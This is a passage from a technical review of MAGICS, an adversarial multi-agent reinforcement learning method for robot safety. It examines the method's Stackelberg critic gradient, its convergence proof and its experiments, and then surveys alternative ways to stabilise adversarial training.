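The MAGICS paper prints this formula with Vω − Vπ in the bracket, which has the opposite sign. The sign shown here matches the single-agent version by Zheng and colleagues. It also makes sense because if the critic's estimate is too low, a policy change that raises the true value increases the error, so the derivative should be positive.

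The slip is harmless in print, but in code it would reverse the correction. In the three-number example, a reversed h₂ gives DωL = −3 at the start, and the critic would diverge three times as fast as with no correction.

### What the correction costs

Computing the Stackelberg gradient takes eight calls to the differentiation software. Two differentiate J by the actors' parameters, three build the blocks of H, two build h₂, and one forms the final product. Before the last call, the program solves a linear system for H⁻¹h₂. It doesn't need to store h₁ as a matrix, because the last call can differentiate the product of the actors' gradients with H⁻¹h₂ directly.

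In the A2C version, one step with this gradient takes about 5.5 times as much computation as a plain gradient step. In the SAC version it takes about 10.5 times as much, because each call works back through a much larger chain of calculations.

H is also large. With two actors of 10,000 parameters each, it has 400 million entries and takes up 1.6 gigabytes at four bytes per entry. A common way to avoid storing such a matrix is to compute only its products with vectors. Wang and colleagues rule this out because, they say, the blocks of H come from different loss functions. But their formula for H contains only second derivatives of J, so the objection is hard to follow.

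For SAC, MAGICS uses the *empirical Fisher* matrix, which replaces second derivatives with products of first derivatives. For each sampled action, the program computes the gradient v of the action's log-probability and forms the matrix vvᵀ. It then combines these matrices over the samples. This reduces the computation per step to about 1.8 times that of a plain step.

The substitute is a sum of matrices vvᵀ, so it can never have a negative eigenvalue. At a strict local minimax equilibrium, however, H has as many negative eigenvalues as the controller has parameters, and as many positive ones as the adversary has parameters. The program must therefore supply the negative signs in some other way, which Wang and colleagues don't explain.

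Inverting H can also be numerically unstable. If H has an eigenvalue close to zero, a small sampling error in H produces a large error in H⁻¹. Zheng and colleagues had the same problem with the matrix of the critic's second derivatives, so they added λ times the identity matrix to it before inverting. The leader's update follows the full Stackelberg gradient when λ is near zero and approaches the plain gradient as λ grows.

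This remedy doesn't transfer directly to MAGICS, since adding λ to a negative eigenvalue can bring it closer to zero. In the three-number example, the eigenvalues of H are about 1.78 and −0.28, so λ = 0.28 would leave the matrix almost impossible to invert.

Prakash, He and colleagues (2025), in *Bilevel Policy Optimization with Nyström Hypergradients*, propose a different remedy for single-agent learning with a leading actor, using the Nyström method to approximate a large matrix from a small part of it. They prove that if the critic's objective has a linear parametrization, training reaches, with high probability and in polynomial time, a point that meets the necessary conditions for a local Stackelberg equilibrium.

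### The convergence theorem

The main theorem of the MAGICS paper concerns an equilibrium (ω\*, θ\*, ψ\*) of the three-player game. At such a point, the actors are at a strict local minimax equilibrium for the critic ω\*. The critic's Stackelberg gradient is zero, and its second total derivative is positive definite, so ω\* is a local minimum of the error after the actors have responded. The theorem makes four assumptions:

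1. L and J have continuous second derivatives. The three gradients DωL, ∇θJ and ∇ψJ are *Lipschitz*, which means that they change by at most a fixed multiple of any change in the parameters, and DωL is bounded.
2. For both the critic and the controller, the learning rates add up to infinity over endless training, but their squares add up to a finite number.
3. The critic's learning rate becomes negligible compared with the controller's, so that αᶜ/αᵘ tends to zero.
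4. The errors in the estimated gradients average to zero at every step, whatever has happened before.

Under these assumptions, there is a finite ratio τ\* and a neighbourhood of the equilibrium such that, for every τ above τ\*, training that starts in the neighbourhood converges to the equilibrium with probability one.

At step k, learning rates of 1/k for the critic and 1/k^0.6 for the controller would meet the second and third conditions. After a million steps, the critic's rate is 0.4% of the controller's, and the rates have added up to about 14 for the critic and about 626 for the controller.

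In MAGICS, the critic learns slowly enough for the actors to adapt to it. A leading actor requires the reverse: in the convergence theorem of Zheng and colleagues, the actor's learning rate must become negligible compared with the critic's, so that the critic can evaluate each policy before the policy changes much.

### How the proof works

The proof begins by rewriting the critic's update in terms of the controller's learning rate:

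ω ← ω − αᵘ ζ, where ζ = (αᶜ/αᵘ) (DωL + noise)

Since αᶜ/αᵘ tends to zero, so does ζ. The critic therefore barely changes on the actors' timescale, and the actors play a zero-sum game with a nearly fixed payoff function.

For one frozen critic ω̄, Fiez and Ratliff's theorem gives a finite threshold for the ratio τ, above which the actors' equilibrium is stable. But the critic drifts, so one ratio has to work for every value ω may take along the way. The threshold for ω̄ is the largest positive eigenvalue of a certain matrix of second derivatives. Wang and colleagues argue that if this matrix changes by at most C times the distance ω moves, the threshold for any critic within ε of ω̄ is at most the threshold for ω̄ plus Cε. This sum is finite, and any ratio above it works for all of those critics.

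As printed, this lemma has the actors converging to the same θ\* and ψ\* for every nearby critic. In general, their equilibrium changes with ω. In the three-number example, it is (ω, −2ω). The main proof accounts for this with the implicit function theorem, which guarantees that the actors have a unique equilibrium that varies smoothly with ω for ω close to ω\*.

Real training takes discrete steps with noisy gradients, while the stability result is about smooth differential equations. *Stochastic approximation*, a theory of algorithms that take ever smaller steps in noisy directions, connects the two. The learning rates have an infinite sum, so the parameters can still move any distance. Their squares have a finite sum, which makes the noise that accumulates late in training negligible. The noisy updates therefore follow the path of the differential equations more and more closely. Near a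 stable equilibrium, that path converges to the equilibrium, and so do the updates.

The critic updates more slowly than the actors, so on its timescale they have effectively already converged to θ\*(ω) and ψ\*(ω). The critic therefore descends the gradient of L(ω, θ\*(ω), ψ\*(ω)), which depends only on ω and has a local minimum at ω\*. If the critic starts close enough to ω\*, it converges there, and the actors converge to θ\*(ω\*) and ψ\*(ω\*).

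The two-timescale argument comes from a 2019 paper by Fiez and colleagues, which has a slow leader and a fast follower and includes an extension to several followers. In *Implicit Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (2020), Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff proved local convergence for one leader and one follower in general-sum games with noisy gradients. Wang and colleagues replace the follower with the pair of actors and add a new lemma showing that one ratio works for all nearby critics.

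### False solutions with three players

The paper's Proposition 1 concerns points where all three gradients are zero but which are not equilibria. For each such point, there is a finite ratio τ₀ such that the point is unstable under the differential equations that describe training whenever τ > τ₀.

The proposition relies on a lemma that extends Fiez and Ratliff's instability theorem from a fixed payoff to a neighbourhood of critics. The lemma requires ∇²ψJ to be invertible, but this condition is missing from the statement of the proposition.

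The lemma also covers only points where the two actors fail the minimax tests. It leaves out cases where the actors pass and the critic fails, for instance because ω is at a local maximum of the critic's own error, so the proposition is broader than the lemma that supports it. The 2020 paper by Fiez and colleagues could not exclude stable points of this general kind in general-sum games, although in zero-sum games its leader-follower updates are attracted only to strict Stackelberg equilibria.

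### The safety version

*MAGICS-Safety* applies the method to the safety value. It starts from the SAC version and replaces the target r + γQ in the critic's loss with the target from the discounted Isaacs equation, given in the first section. The payoff J keeps its two bonuses for randomness but uses only the first Q network's value instead of the smaller of the two networks' values. The critic is still the leader, and its update has the same form, ∇ωL − h₁ᵀH⁻¹h₂, with the new L and J.

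Theorem 3 in the paper states that MAGICS-Safety converges under the same assumptions. It needs no separate proof, because the main theorem does not depend on what L and J measure. (The printed theorem compares the critic's learning rate with the adversary's instead of the controller's, but these two differ only by the constant factor τ.)

On this basis, Wang and colleagues describe their algorithm as, to the best of their knowledge, the "first provably-convergent multi-agent neural safety synthesis approach". Earlier work had only some of these features. Zheng and colleagues proved convergence for an actor and a critic without an adversary, and Fiez and Ratliff proved it for two opponents without a learned critic. Wang and colleagues cite these as the two results they combine. Zhang and colleagues had proved convergence for adversarial training in control, but only for linear systems with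 exact gradients, where neither player needs a neural network. ISAACS trains the same three networks for the same purpose but has no convergence theorem.

"Provably convergent" here means that the network parameters converge locally. The theorem assumes that an equilibrium exists and gives no bound on the number of training steps needed to reach it.

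## What the MAGICS experiments found

The convergence theorem guarantees that training will reach an equilibrium if it starts close enough to one, but not that the resulting controller will perform well. Wang and colleagues tested the controllers' performance in two simulated tasks and on a real four-legged robot. They expected MAGICS to be more likely than ordinary adversarial training to produce strong policies for both players.

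### Three ways to train the same networks

Wang and colleagues took the simulated tasks from OpenAI Gym, a standard collection of single-agent test problems, and added an adversary to each. In the pendulum task, the controller applies a torque to swing a rod upright and keep it there, while the adversary applies its own torque. In the half-cheetah task, the controller drives the six joints of a two-legged runner, while the adversary applies extra torque to the runner's paws.

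The experiments compared three training methods on each task. MAGICS uses an adversary that learns faster and a critic that follows its Stackelberg gradient. The *ablation*, a version of MAGICS with one part removed, keeps the faster adversary but trains the critic with its plain gradient. The *baseline* uses plain gradients and one learning rate for all the networks. All other settings were identical.

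Wang and colleagues ran all three with A2C and again with SAC. In the SAC runs, MAGICS used the empirical Fisher matrix, so it only approximated the gradient in the theorem.

Afterwards, every controller played every adversary, in five sets of 100 games per pairing. Both tasks use ordinary rewards rather than the safety value, so they test MAGICS in general. Only the real-robot experiment uses MAGICS-Safety.

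### The pendulum

The controller wins a game if it gets the rod upright with more than five seconds left and then keeps it within 10° of vertical. The table gives the percentage of games each controller won.

| Controller | MAGICS adversary | Ablation adversary | Baseline adversary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MAGICS, A2C | 78.8 | 67.4 | 74.6 |
| Ablation, A2C | 36.4 | 40.6 | 38.2 |
| Baseline, A2C | 59.6 | 58.0 | 53.0 |
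| MAGICS, SAC | 66.5 | 63.25 | 80.75 |
| Ablation, SAC | 51.5 | 57.5 | 83.0 |
| Baseline, SAC | 61.25 | 60.25 | 80.25 |

With A2C, the MAGICS controller is clearly the best against every adversary. Wang and colleagues credit the Stackelberg gradient with raising the win rate by about 38%, which is the gap in percentage points between MAGICS and the ablation when each controller faces its own adversary. The gap between MAGICS and the baseline is 26 points.

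With SAC, MAGICS beats the baseline by at most five percentage points, and the ablation does better than both against the baseline's adversary. Chance could easily produce a gap that size in a few hundred games. The number of games is unclear, because 500 games can't produce a win rate of 63.25%, though all the SAC figures are consistent with 400. A bigger uncertainty is how much the results would change if the networks were trained again, and the paper gives no spread for the pendulum results.

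The SAC results also show that a controller's win rate against its own adversary can mislead, because it depends on how strong that adversary is. The baseline controller scores higher on this measure, winning 80% of games compared with 67% for the MAGICS controller. But the baseline's adversary is weak: all three controllers beat it at least 80% of the time. Against the MAGICS adversary, the baseline controller wins only 61% of games.

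### The half-cheetah

The half-cheetah earns reward by running to the right as fast and as long as it can. The table gives the average reward per game and the paper's reported spread.

| Controller | MAGICS adversary | Ablation adversary | Baseline adversary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MAGICS, A2C | 972 ± 289 | 968 ± 377 | 1,122 ± 137 |
| Ablation, A2C | 316 ± 282 | 285 ± 275 | 326 ± 277 |
| Baseline, A2C | 361 ± 155 | 336 ± 116 | 409 ± 118 |
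| MAGICS, SAC | 1,444 ± 143 | 1,459 ± 145 | 1,557 ± 114 |
| Ablation, SAC | 1,218 ± 52 | 1,207 ± 75 | 1,229 ± 52 |
| Baseline, SAC | 990 ± 343 | 1,017 ± 326 | 1,021 ± 322 |

With A2C, the MAGICS controller earned a reward of 972 against its own adversary, and the baseline controller earned 409 against its own, a ratio of 2.4. Wang and colleagues report a ratio of about 2.7, which matches the table if both controllers face the same adversary, either MAGICS's or the baseline's. With SAC, the MAGICS controller earned 1,444 against its own adversary, and the baseline earned 1,021 against its own.

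The paper doesn't explain what the spreads measure. If they are standard deviations over five training runs, the gap between MAGICS and the baseline is about four standard errors with A2C and nearly three with SAC. That would make these results fairly solid, though five runs is a small sample.

When the adversary knocked the runner over, the baseline A2C controller never got it back up, and the runner moved along on its face and back, wiggling its feet. The MAGICS A2C controller used the momentum of a forward fall to roll the runner back onto its feet.

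### Exploiters borrowed from the rival method

For the A2C half-cheetah, Wang and colleagues also took the best controller from each method and plotted its reward against the other method's strongest and weakest adversaries, which they call *exploiters*. They report that the MAGICS controller lost only a little reward even against the strongest baseline adversary, while the baseline controller did extremely poorly against the MAGICS adversaries.

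The averages in the table show a smaller effect than the plot. The baseline controller's reward falls by 12% when it faces the MAGICS adversary instead of its own. The MAGICS controller earns more reward against the baseline's adversary than against its own. The plot features the best controllers and the extreme adversaries, which may explain some of the difference between the plot and the table.

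Neither comparison tests exploitability thoroughly, because each adversary had learned to beat a different controller from the one it faced. A new adversary trained against the frozen MAGICS controller, as in the tests by Timbers and colleagues, might find much more damaging torques than the baseline's adversary did, so the experiment gives little evidence about the controller's worst case.

### The ablation does worse than the baseline

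With A2C, the ablation has the lowest score against every adversary on both tasks. This is odd because the convergence proof relies on the faster adversary, which the ablation includes and the baseline lacks. Wang and colleagues don't comment on this result.

The table averages each controller's results over the three adversaries to show the effect of each change separately. It lists the baseline first, then the ablation, which adds the faster adversary, and then MAGICS, which also adds the Stackelberg gradient.

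| Task | Baseline | Effect of faster adversary | Further effect of Stackelberg gradient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pendulum, A2C | 57% | −18 points | +35 points |
| Pendulum, SAC | 67% | −3 points | +6 points |
| Half-cheetah, A2C | 368 | −59 | +711 |
| Half-cheetah, SAC | 1,009 | +209 | +269 |

The Stackelberg gradient helps in all four cases, and with A2C it accounts for all of MAGICS's advantage. The faster adversary clearly hurts the A2C pendulum controller, while its other two negative effects are small enough to be noise. The faster adversary seems to help only the SAC half-cheetah, where it also cuts the spread by more than three quarters.

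Training the adversary with a faster learning rate seems to make it stronger. The baseline's adversary is the easiest to play against in nine of the twelve rows of the two results tables, all except the three A2C pendulum rows. The ablation's adversary is about as strong as the MAGICS adversary, which suggests that the learning rate is responsible rather than the critic's gradient.

Wang and colleagues instead conclude from the pendulum results that the MAGICS adversary "can resoundingly defeat" the other controllers, and they credit the critic's gradient. But with A2C, the baseline controller beats that adversary in 59.6% of games, the controller's best result against any of the three adversaries.

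A stronger adversary can leave the controller worse off without contradicting the theorem, which covers only training that starts near an equilibrium. These networks presumably started far from one. Early in training, a fast adversary may beat the controller so consistently that the controller learns little, as earlier work on adversarial training found. Even if the ablation did converge, the theorem doesn't establish whether the equilibrium it reaches is better or worse than whatever the baseline settles on.

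The ratio τ may also have been badly chosen. If it was below the threshold, the theorem didn't apply, and if it was far above the threshold, the controller may have learned too slowly. The paper doesn't report τ or any of the learning rates. The ablation's critic may also have learned more slowly than the baseline's, since the theorem requires a slow critic and the baseline uses equal rates throughout. In that case, the poor result might have come from the actors following an out-of-date critic rather than from the faster adversary.

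A fourth version, with the Stackelberg gradient and equal learning rates, would have helped to settle this. If it did as well as MAGICS, the faster adversary would be unnecessary in these tasks. If it did badly, both parts would be necessary. Training without an adversary would also have been informative, because Zheng and colleagues had already found that a leading critic often improved one single-agent algorithm. Some of the gain may therefore be unrelated to the contest between controller and adversary.

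In later work from the same research group, Oh and colleagues describe training their four-legged robot's networks with a faster adversary, but they don't mention a Stackelberg gradient for the critic. If their description is complete, they used essentially the ablation's recipe, and their gentler filter still kept the robot safe in all 50 simulated trials. Like SAC, their method used a replay buffer and an exploration bonus, and the ablation did much better with SAC than with A2C.

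### Tugging a real robot

The hardware experiment used a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot about the size of a dog, with 36 state variables and 12 motorized joints. The robot sensed its own motion, its joint positions and speeds, and whether each foot was touching the ground, but it had no vision. Wang and colleagues compared MAGICS-Safety with what they call the former state of the art, ISAACS, a method by Hsu and colleagues.

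Both methods trained in simulation for 1.5 million steps, with the same network architecture and an adversary that could tug with up to 50 newtons. On the robot, each learned policy ran inside a safety filter that intervened based on the learned value. A person then tugged the robot from different angles with varying force.

With MAGICS-Safety, the robot stayed up for the whole 25-second test, although the tugs peaked above 120 newtons, more than twice the training limit. With ISAACS, it fell even though the tugs peaked below 120 newtons.

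The paper doesn't report the number of trials, and it plots a single record of the forces for each policy. If each policy had only one trial, the result is weak evidence, because two equally good policies that each had an even chance of falling would produce it one time in four.

Tugs by hand are also hard to compare, because whether a robot falls depends on the direction and duration of the pull and the position of the robot's feet, as well as on the peak force. A jerk of 120 newtons lasting a tenth of a second delivers 12 newton-seconds of momentum, while a pull of 40 newtons lasting half a second delivers 20. The ISAACS robot may therefore have faced the harder test despite the lower peak force. The paper doesn't report whether the person tugging knew which policy was running.

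The leash test mostly shows that the policy can cope with some forces stronger than any it trained on, which is useful in practice but different from the theory's guarantee. Even a perfectly repeatable version would not measure worst-case safety, because a person tugging a leash doesn't search for the most damaging pull. A robot that survives a 120-newton pull by hand might still fall to a well-timed pull of 50 newtons. The pulls also exceeded the disturbance bound, so even an exact safety value would not have guaranteed safety against them.

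Oh and colleagues measured robustness with a better design, though only in simulation. They trained an adversary against a range of control policies and used it to test every filter. If a filter survives all 50 trials, its true success rate against that adversary is unlikely to be below about 94%, whereas after a single successful trial the rate could plausibly be as low as 5%.

The hardware test had no ablation, so it also can't show which part of MAGICS helped. ISAACS already has a faster adversary, but it differs from MAGICS-Safety in other ways besides the critic's gradient, such as its leaderboard.

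The comparison wasn't equal in computing time either. A Stackelberg gradient step takes longer than a plain one, even with the Fisher approximation, so MAGICS used more computing time when both methods ran for 1.5 million steps. The difference was even larger in the A2C simulations. Extra steps might not have helped the A2C half-cheetah baseline, which Wang and colleagues describe as having converged, but an engineer could also use the extra time to train several baseline policies and keep the best.

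### No independent replication so far

As of December 2026, no outside group appears to have published a run of MAGICS. Wu and colleagues used it to train safety filters for robots in a competitive game, and tested the complete system against a person in ten hardware trials for each role. This shows that the method is usable beyond the original experiments. But two of them also worked on MAGICS, and their paper compares ways of training the task policy, not the filter. Another method that produced an equally good filter would give much the same results.

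Teoh and colleagues, who are from other universities, cite MAGICS but compare their method with ISAACS instead. The two A2C tasks therefore remain the best evidence for the Stackelberg gradient. Repeating them with more training runs and adding the missing fourth version would take far fewer resources than another robot experiment.

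## Other ways to make adversarial training settle

MAGICS lets the players learn together and corrects the critic's gradient. Other methods change the opponents the controller trains against, the payoff, the number of steps each player takes, or how the adversary finds its moves. None of their convergence proofs covers neural networks in general.

| Method | How it counters cycling | Games with a convergence proof | What converges | Main cost |
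| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Averaging | The controller trains against all past opponents | Payoff concave in θ and convex in ψ, exact best replies | The average strategy | Storing old opponents or controllers |
| Penalty on extreme policies | Each player has one best reply, which changes smoothly | Some games with finitely many states and actions | The last policy | It solves a softened game |
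| Nested training | The adversary nearly finishes learning before each controller step | Convex-concave games | An average of the controller's strategies | Many adversary steps per controller step |
| Population of opponents | The controller trains against a mixture of adversaries | Finite games, exact best replies | A mixture of policies | A new training run for each opponent |
| Planned adversary | A search replaces the adversary's network | None | No proof | It needs the equations of motion |

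### Averaging over past opponents

In the penalty game, J = θψ, descent-ascent never settles, but the average of the points it visits approaches the solution. The theory of *regret* explains why. A player's regret after T rounds is the extra payoff it would have earned by playing the best single strategy in every round against the same opponent moves.

*Follow-the-regularized-leader* is a standard method for keeping regret low. (Its "leader" is the best strategy so far, not the leader of a Stackelberg game.) In each round, the player picks the strategy that would have done best against all opponents so far, after subtracting a penalty for extreme choices. With a penalty of θ²/(2η), the goalkeeper maximizes

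θ(ψ₁ + … + ψₜ) − θ²/(2η)

and so chooses θ = η(ψ₁ + … + ψₜ). Each new kick adds ηψ to θ, which is exactly the plain gradient step. If both players use this rule, their latest strategies still cycle, and only the averages settle.

So and colleagues prove a version of this result in which the adversary makes an exact best reply in every round. If J is concave in θ and convex in ψ, the average strategies θ̄ and ψ̄ satisfy

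max over θ of J(θ, ψ̄) − min over ψ of J(θ̄, ψ) ≤ regret / T

The left side is zero only at a Nash equilibrium. Regret grows no faster than √T, so the gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T, and halving this bound takes four times as many rounds.

An average controller is awkward to build, because averaging the weights of two neural networks does not average their behaviour. An engineer could store many controllers and pick one at random for each run, but this is a poor substitute when safety matters. If half of the stored controllers fall when shoved left and the other half fall when shoved right, either shove will succeed half the time.

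So and colleagues therefore average the opponents instead. Their controller takes each gradient step against all the past worst cases, while the adversary responds to the current controller. In the penalty game, the kicker always shoots hard to the side the goalkeeper has left open, but the goalkeeper responds only to the average kick so far. As kicks accumulate, each new one changes that average less, and the goalkeeper's latest strategy now converges, though slowly. With a step size of 0.01, a goalkeeper who starts at 1 swings to about −0.39 after 200 rounds, 0.29 after 500 and −0.24 after 880.

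This practical rule comes from a penalty centred on the current policy with a weight that grows as t, whereas the proof uses a penalty with a fixed centre and a weight that grows as √t. As So and colleagues acknowledge, their problems also may not meet the conditions on J, and they only approximate the adversary's best reply.

In *feasibility-guided exploration*, the adversary chooses the conditions of each run before it starts, such as the initial state or the grip of the road. If it can choose hopeless conditions, such as a snowstorm and a speed at which no driver could stop, every policy gets the same worst score and the controller has nothing to learn from. The method therefore keeps a record of conditions that some policy has survived. In a deterministic simulator, one safe run proves that a condition is survivable, but a crash doesn't prove that it is hopeless, because a better policy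 might have avoided it. A classifier trained on this record steers the adversary away from hopeless conditions. The controller also trains on conditions that the classifier still rejects, so that the record can grow.

The tests included a car that had to drive through a narrow gap, a hopping robot that had to recover at a gap between two platforms, and a simulated aircraft. On difficult starting conditions, the method kept the system safe in over 50% more cases than the best existing method. A variant of the 2017 scheme by Pinto and colleagues came second on the difficult conditions in three of five environments. But it also failed on more of the conditions that simple random training could handle than any other method did, which So and colleagues attribute to unstable training.

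These scores come from three training runs per method and depend on which methods were tested. A condition counted as survivable only if at least one of those methods survived it, so conditions that no method survived did not lower any method's score.

### Penalties that leave a single solution

A small quadratic penalty on each player was enough to make the penalty game converge. For policies that choose at random from a finite set of actions, researchers usually penalize the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence* from a fixed reference policy:

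KL(π ‖ π_ref) = sum over actions a of π(a) log( π(a) / π_ref(a) )

The divergence is zero when the two policies are the same and grows as they become more different. If the reference policy chooses all actions equally often, the penalty has the same effect as a bonus for *entropy*, a measure of randomness.

With a penalty of strength β, the adversary's best reply is to choose each disturbance d with probability proportional to π_ref(d) exp(−J(d)/β). Suppose one shove leaves the robot a margin of 0.5 and another leaves 0.3. Without a penalty, the adversary always picks the second shove, then switches entirely to the first as soon as the controller's learning makes the first margin smaller. With β = 0.1 and a uniform reference, it picks the second shove 88% of the time, and this share changes smoothly as the margins change.

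However, the penalty weakens the adversary. In this example, the penalized game has a value of 0.36, while the true worst case is 0.3. The error is at most β log 2, or 0.07 here, and shrinks as β does.

*Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, published in October 2026, uses such penalties on both players in a game from language-model training. The leader writes an answer to a prompt, and the follower reads it and writes an alternative. Five preference models predict which of the two answers people would prefer, and the payoff is how much the models disagree. The follower tries to increase the disagreement and the leader tries to reduce it, so that the game turns up comparisons the models may have wrong.

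The theorem covers any payoff in a one-round game of this form with finitely many prompts and answers. In the terms of a safety game, the adversary sees the control u and updates its probabilities by

new π(d|u) ∝ π(d|u)^(1−ηβ) · π_ref(d|u)^(ηβ) · exp(−η J(u, d))

Taking logarithms shows that, apart from a normalizing constant, each step multiplies the gap between log π and the logarithm of the best reply by 1 − ηβ. If ηβ is 0.1, the gap shrinks by 10% per step.

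The controller's policy doesn't appear in this update. The adversary keeps separate probabilities for each control, and the payoff of each pair of actions never changes, so the adversary's learning does not depend on the controller's and the two cannot cycle. The adversary settles by itself, and the controller then settles against it at its own rate, provided that the controller's ηβ is smaller than the adversary's. In the penalty game, the kicker would see the dive before shooting. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* also needs the penalties to guarantee a unique solution, since a game of this kind can have several without them.

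The neural-network version has no such theorem. Its training often became unstable, so the researchers had to start with equal learning rates and gradually raise the follower's rate relative to the leader's. The trained pair still learned to provoke disagreement. On new prompts, 33.7% of its comparisons passed a threshold that only 10% of the untrained pair's comparisons passed.

### Games with many steps

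A robot's game lasts for many steps, so the payoff of a push now depends on how both sides play later. *Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation Against an Adaptive Adversary* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that the last policy converges in another game with many steps. A firm with limited stock serves a fixed number of requests, and an adversary chooses each request after seeing what stock is left. Both players receive an entropy bonus.

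The proof works backwards from the last period. There is no future to consider there, so the firm's policy settles first, followed by the adversary's. Once play in that period is stable, the period before it can settle, and so on back to the start. The distance to the solution of the penalized game shrinks geometrically from any starting policies until it reaches an error floor of 4ε/β, where ε combines the critic's error with the error in each policy step.

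The theorem also requires the combined error ε to be at most β/(16H) for a game of H periods. The penalty can reduce the firm's guaranteed revenue by up to βH log(AB), where A and B are the largest numbers of choices available to the firm and the adversary. Suppose there are 10 periods, each worth at most 1, with 1,024 possible product displays and 6 types of customer. With β = 0.01, the penalty could reduce guaranteed revenue by up to 0.87 out of a possible 10, and ε must be at most about 0.00006. A smaller β reduces the possible revenue loss but makes the error limit even harder to meet.

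On instances small enough to solve exactly, the learned policies secured 99.9% of the best guaranteed revenue. Two standard rules, each tested on a different type of problem, secured 93.5% and 75.0%. On larger instances with neural networks, which the theorem does not cover, the learned policies beat the same rules by an average of 3.4% and 71%, respectively.

This result has limited relevance to robot safety because the order of moves is different. The firm sees each request before it responds, whereas in the Isaacs equation the controller commits first, and whether any safe state exists can depend on that order.

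### What "exact" updates exclude

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) trains simulated self-driving cars against an attacker network that generates the paths of other traffic. A KL penalty keeps the attacker close to a model of ordinary driving. The paper proves that the players converge to a unique Nash equilibrium "under exact inner optimization and policy improvement".

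The proof uses a recursive equation that, like the discounted Isaacs equation, has only one solution. It reaches that solution by applying the equation's right-hand side repeatedly, each time solving the maximum and the minimum completely in every state. The proof therefore avoids the cause of cycling in practice, which is that players respond to out-of-date versions of each other.

Real training departs from this in several ways. It chooses attacks from a limited set of paths that the network proposes, because it cannot sample from the attacker's ideal distribution. It also compares each path geometrically with routes the driver took recently, instead of simulating the driver's reaction. In a check against 12,800 full simulations, this shortcut ranked pairs of attacks correctly 80% of the time. The attacks it selected left the driver with an average return of 29.9, while the most damaging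 candidates would have left 27.6. Finally, both networks learn by gradient steps, which may not reach the best attack or the best driving policy.

The solution to the paper's equation is a Nash equilibrium only if the order of moves makes no difference. As in the Isaacs equation, the maximum is over the driver's single actions and the attacker's minimum is inside it, so the attacker effectively sees the driver's action. The order matters in a penalty kick, for example, where a goalkeeper does better by diving at random than by showing the kicker which way he will go.

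The practical results are still encouraging. Averaged over six learning algorithms and five test environments, cars trained this way crashed in 24.0% of runs, compared with 32.0% for cars trained on replayed traffic and 27.9% for an earlier adversarial method. Results were worse when the attacker always chose the worst path than when its choice was partly random, probably because the attacks overwhelmed the driver early in training.

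### Solving for the adversary before each step

Another approach lets the controller anticipate the adversary's response. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training*, Huang and colleagues do this by making the controller the leader and updating it along its total derivative. The same correction turned the goalkeeper's spiral inward in the penalty game. They also add a term to the adversary's objective to keep it from making the task unsolvable. As in MAGICS, the total derivative requires second derivatives, which take a lot of computation.

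Nested training brings the adversary close to its best reply before each controller step, using only first derivatives. By Danskin's theorem, the controller's plain gradient is then nearly the gradient of φ, its worst-case payoff. Goktas, Prakash and Greenwald prove in *Convex-Concave 0-Sum Markov Stackelberg Games* (2023) that this method reaches an approximate Stackelberg equilibrium in polynomial time, even with noisy gradients. The games can have continuous states and actions, and the controller's move may restrict the adversary's options. Ordinary descent-ascent can fail under such restrictions even when the payoff is convex-concave.

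In this theorem, the number of gradient samples grows as 1/(ε²δ²), where ε is the controller's tolerance and δ is the adversary's. Making both tolerances ten times smaller therefore takes about 10,000 times as many samples. The controller's output is a weighted average of the strategies it tried, rather than the last one.

The proof requires the controller's worst-case payoff to have no local peaks outside a single peak region, and the adversary's problem to have the matching shape. Goktas and colleagues give conditions on the rewards, the dynamics and the allowed actions that guarantee this, and they prove that a class of reach-avoid problems meets those conditions. In their experiments, the Stackelberg policies did better than Nash policies at both staying safe and reaching the target.

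The payoff in these problems is a discounted sum of rewards, while the safety value in the problem MAGICS addresses depends on the smallest margin along the way. The leaning robot, where two opposite shoves are equally dangerous, also fails the condition on the adversary, because the adversary's inner learning could settle on the less damaging shove.

### Populations of opponents

Population methods are better suited to the leaning robot. Lanctot and colleagues (2017) introduced the best-known one, *policy-space response oracles*, in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. It stores a growing set of policies for each side and repeats three steps:

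1. Play every stored controller against every stored adversary, and put the average payoffs in a table.
2. Solve the table as a small game, which gives each side a mixture of its stored policies.
3. Train a new controller against the adversaries' mixture and a new adversary against the controllers' mixture, and store both.

If the game has finitely many policies and each new policy is an exact best reply, the process must end at a Nash equilibrium, because eventually no new policy would improve any player's result. In the worst case, it stores every policy in the game before it ends.

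In the leaning-robot example, ordinary training settled with the robot leaning to θ ≈ −1.43 against a shove of 2.85. A new adversary that starts from no shove and takes small steps downhill reaches a shove of −3.43, which makes the robot fall. The controller's best reply to the new shove alone is to lean the other way, to θ ≈ 1.72. Solving the table of two controllers and two adversaries gives each shove a probability of one half. The next controller, trained against that mixture, stands almost upright at θ ≈ 0.14 and guarantees a margin of 0.40, close to the best possible 0.5.

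Vinitsky and colleagues (2020) tested a simpler version in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*. They trained several adversaries from different random starts and chose one at random for each episode. New adversaries could easily exploit a controller trained against a single opponent, and training against a population made the controller more robust. The method doesn't solve a table and has no convergence guarantee, but all the adversaries can train at the same time. The ISAACS leaderboard is a related compromise that reuses old opponents from a single training run.

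The full method's guaranteed payoff can get worse from one round to the next, so stopping early is risky. McAleer and colleagues (2022) designed an "anytime" variant to prevent these declines. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (Lanier et al., 2022) adapts policy-space response oracles to robust control and lets the adversary choose only conditions in which success is possible. According to So and colleagues, who used this adaptation as a baseline, it takes a lot of computation because it trains a separate policy for every condition it evaluates.

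### Planning the adversary's moves

*MPC-guided Adversarial DeepReach* (MADR), by Teoh and colleagues, trains one network to estimate the safety value V and derives both players' actions from the slope of V, so it has no actor networks. The controller pushes the state in the direction that raises V fastest, and the adversary in the direction that lowers it fastest. This works because MADR assumes that the control and the disturbance enter the equations of motion as separate added terms.

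The network is trained partly to satisfy the continuous-time version of the Isaacs equation, a technique called *DeepReach*. It also trains on data from *model predictive control* (MPC), which simulates many possible action sequences and keeps the best. From a random state, the planner tries 100 control sequences in each of 10 rounds of refinement, while the adversary chooses disturbances using the gradient of the current V. The best sequence's margin becomes a training target. The planner also runs with the roles reversed, searching for the most damaging disturbances.

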